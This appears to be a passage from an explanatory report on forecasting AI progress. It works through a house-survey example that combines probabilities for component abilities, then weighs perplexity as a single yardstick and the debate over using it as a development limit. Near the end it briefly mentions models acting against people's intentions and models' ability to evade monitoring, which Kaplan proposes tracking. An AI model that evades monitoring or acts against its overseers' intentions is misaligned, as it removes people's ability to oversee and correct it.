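The forecaster begins by defining the outcome so that two people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened. "AI can survey houses" is too vague, but the forecaster could specify that an AI system receives a video of each of 100 houses, together with the property's records, and that independent surveyors accept at least 90 of its reports without changes. The definition also has to include who films the house and what equipment they may use.

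The next step is to list the abilities that the outcome requires and give each a probability of being good enough in time:

- finding and reading the property's records: 90%;
- estimating the cost of repairs: 80%;
- spotting defects in the video: 50%.

Models already read documents well, so the trend in existing scores is a reasonable guide to future progress there. For an ability that AI barely has, past scores are less informative, as Erdil argued, and the forecaster should look at the available data and at how easily developers can check the answers. Projections for broad groups of abilities, such as the four-ability index described earlier, are a starting point, but abilities within a group can improve at very different rates, as following a line and counting did within "vision".

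To combine the probabilities, the forecaster has to decide how far the abilities depend on one another. If they are independent, the chance of having all three is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, or 36%.

If they are fully dependent, so that any world in which AI masters the hardest ability is also one in which it masters the other two, the chance is 50%. It can't be higher, because AI has to master the hardest ability in any case. (It could be lower than 36% if progress on one ability took resources from another. The minimum is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.2, or 20%.)

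Progress on the three abilities will usually be partly linked, since new chips or better training would help all of them to some extent. Forecasters can allow for this by imagining two equally likely futures, one with fast progress and one with slow.

| | Records | Repair costs | Defects | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 98% | 95% | 80% | 74% |
| Slow progress | 82% | 65% | 20% | 11% |
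| Average | 90% | 80% | 50% | 43% |

Within each future the abilities are independent, so the last column is the product of the other three. The average of 74% and 11% is 43%. Each ability's overall probability is the same as in the 36% forecast, so the extra seven points come only from recognising that the abilities tend to succeed or fail together.

A substitute for the weak ability would raise the result further. Perhaps AI won't learn to see damp in a video, but whoever films the house could carry a moisture meter and a thermal camera. Suppose there is a 40% chance that such instruments would make up for poor eyesight, independently of whether the eyesight improves. The chance that neither works is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance of finding defects one way or the other rises from 50% to 70%. With independent abilities, the overall forecast becomes:

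0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, or 50%.

The forecast would be 72% if a human surveyor inspected the rooms and the AI did the rest, but that is a different outcome, so the definition has to say what help counts. Forecasters who leave out substitutes will be too pessimistic about when AI becomes useful. If they assume substitutes without checking, they will be too optimistic about when it can work alone.

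If the list omits a required ability, the forecast will be too high. A fourth requirement with an 80% chance, such as knowing when to send for a specialist, would cut the original 36% to 29%. Newman's experience with self-driving cars, described earlier, suggests that people often notice such requirements late. Dividing a job into too many steps can make the forecast too low. Ten independent steps at 90% each have a combined chance of only 35%, and a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more. It helps to estimate each step's chance assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, because the later probabilities should often rise.

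Finally, the forecaster writes down what would change the forecast. Suppose an independent test of spotting defects in photographs is due in mid-2027, and there is a 40% chance that some model passes it. The forecaster might decide in advance that a pass would raise the estimate for defects from 50% to 80%, and that a failure would lower it to 30%. These figures are consistent with the current estimate, because 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. If the abilities are independent, the overall forecast would move from 36% to 58% after a pass or to 22% after a failure.

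The same note should name results that would barely change the forecast. A new record in mathematics might slightly raise the estimated chance of fast progress, but it is not direct evidence about damp walls. Deciding this beforehand makes it harder to overreact to the next headline. It also makes mistakes easier to see. Cotra could see hers after seven weeks, instead of waiting for the end of the year, by comparing a published range with the new measurement.

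### Can one yardstick do the work?

This effort would be unnecessary if a single measurement tracked AI's general ability closely enough. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

The calculation looks at the probability p that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next:

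perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

If a model gives the first piece a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the average of −ln p is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the exponent (1.386 here), which they call log-perplexity or pre-training loss. They measure it before any post-training, on text the model has not seen.

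The proposal came days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) describes a growing fear among researchers that a system able to prove the hypothesis could probably also greatly improve how developers build and train AI. This inference goes from one visible ability to a very different one. A measure of the common source of both abilities would support it better than the proof alone.

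Pachocki thinks perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, should reveal an advance before anyone has found tasks to demonstrate it. On this view, most of the techniques modern AI uses for separate skills draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a vast amount of text. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in it have accompanied gains in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

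OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on unseen material from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year. A forecaster who relied on older benchmarks might have missed this change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the amount of test material was small.

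Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pre-training. Loss is less useful for judging how later training changes the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on Anthropic's score for overall capability.

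| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but had a lower capability score, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) leaves out. Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecaster watching only perplexity would have reported no progress in that period, even though reasoning models appeared during it.

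Kaplan also argued that companies could evade a limit by making the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a crude example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. A limit on pre-training alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

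Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training and is hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki accepts that nobody knows where it is. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity would still be worthwhile, because it would slow development and companies could add other limits. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress such a limit would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. It might not hold, because companies under a limit would put more effort into other kinds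 of improvement.

Companies could undermine a limit on perplexity by evading it, but they have little reason to distort the measure while nobody restricts it, so forecasters can use it now. However, it disagrees with other broad measures. Perplexity shows a sharp break in 2026, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index from METR don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, two models could predict text equally well but differ in what they achieve with an hour of reasoning.

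Even a perfect measure of general progress would not show the order in which abilities will appear. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. In the house-survey example, perplexity should therefore inform the forecaster's estimate of whether progress will be fast or slow. If the sharp fall in 2026 raised the forecaster's probability of fast progress from 50% to 70%, the overall forecast would rise from 43% to 55%. The forecaster would not change the estimated chance of spotting defects in either future until somebody tested a model on houses.
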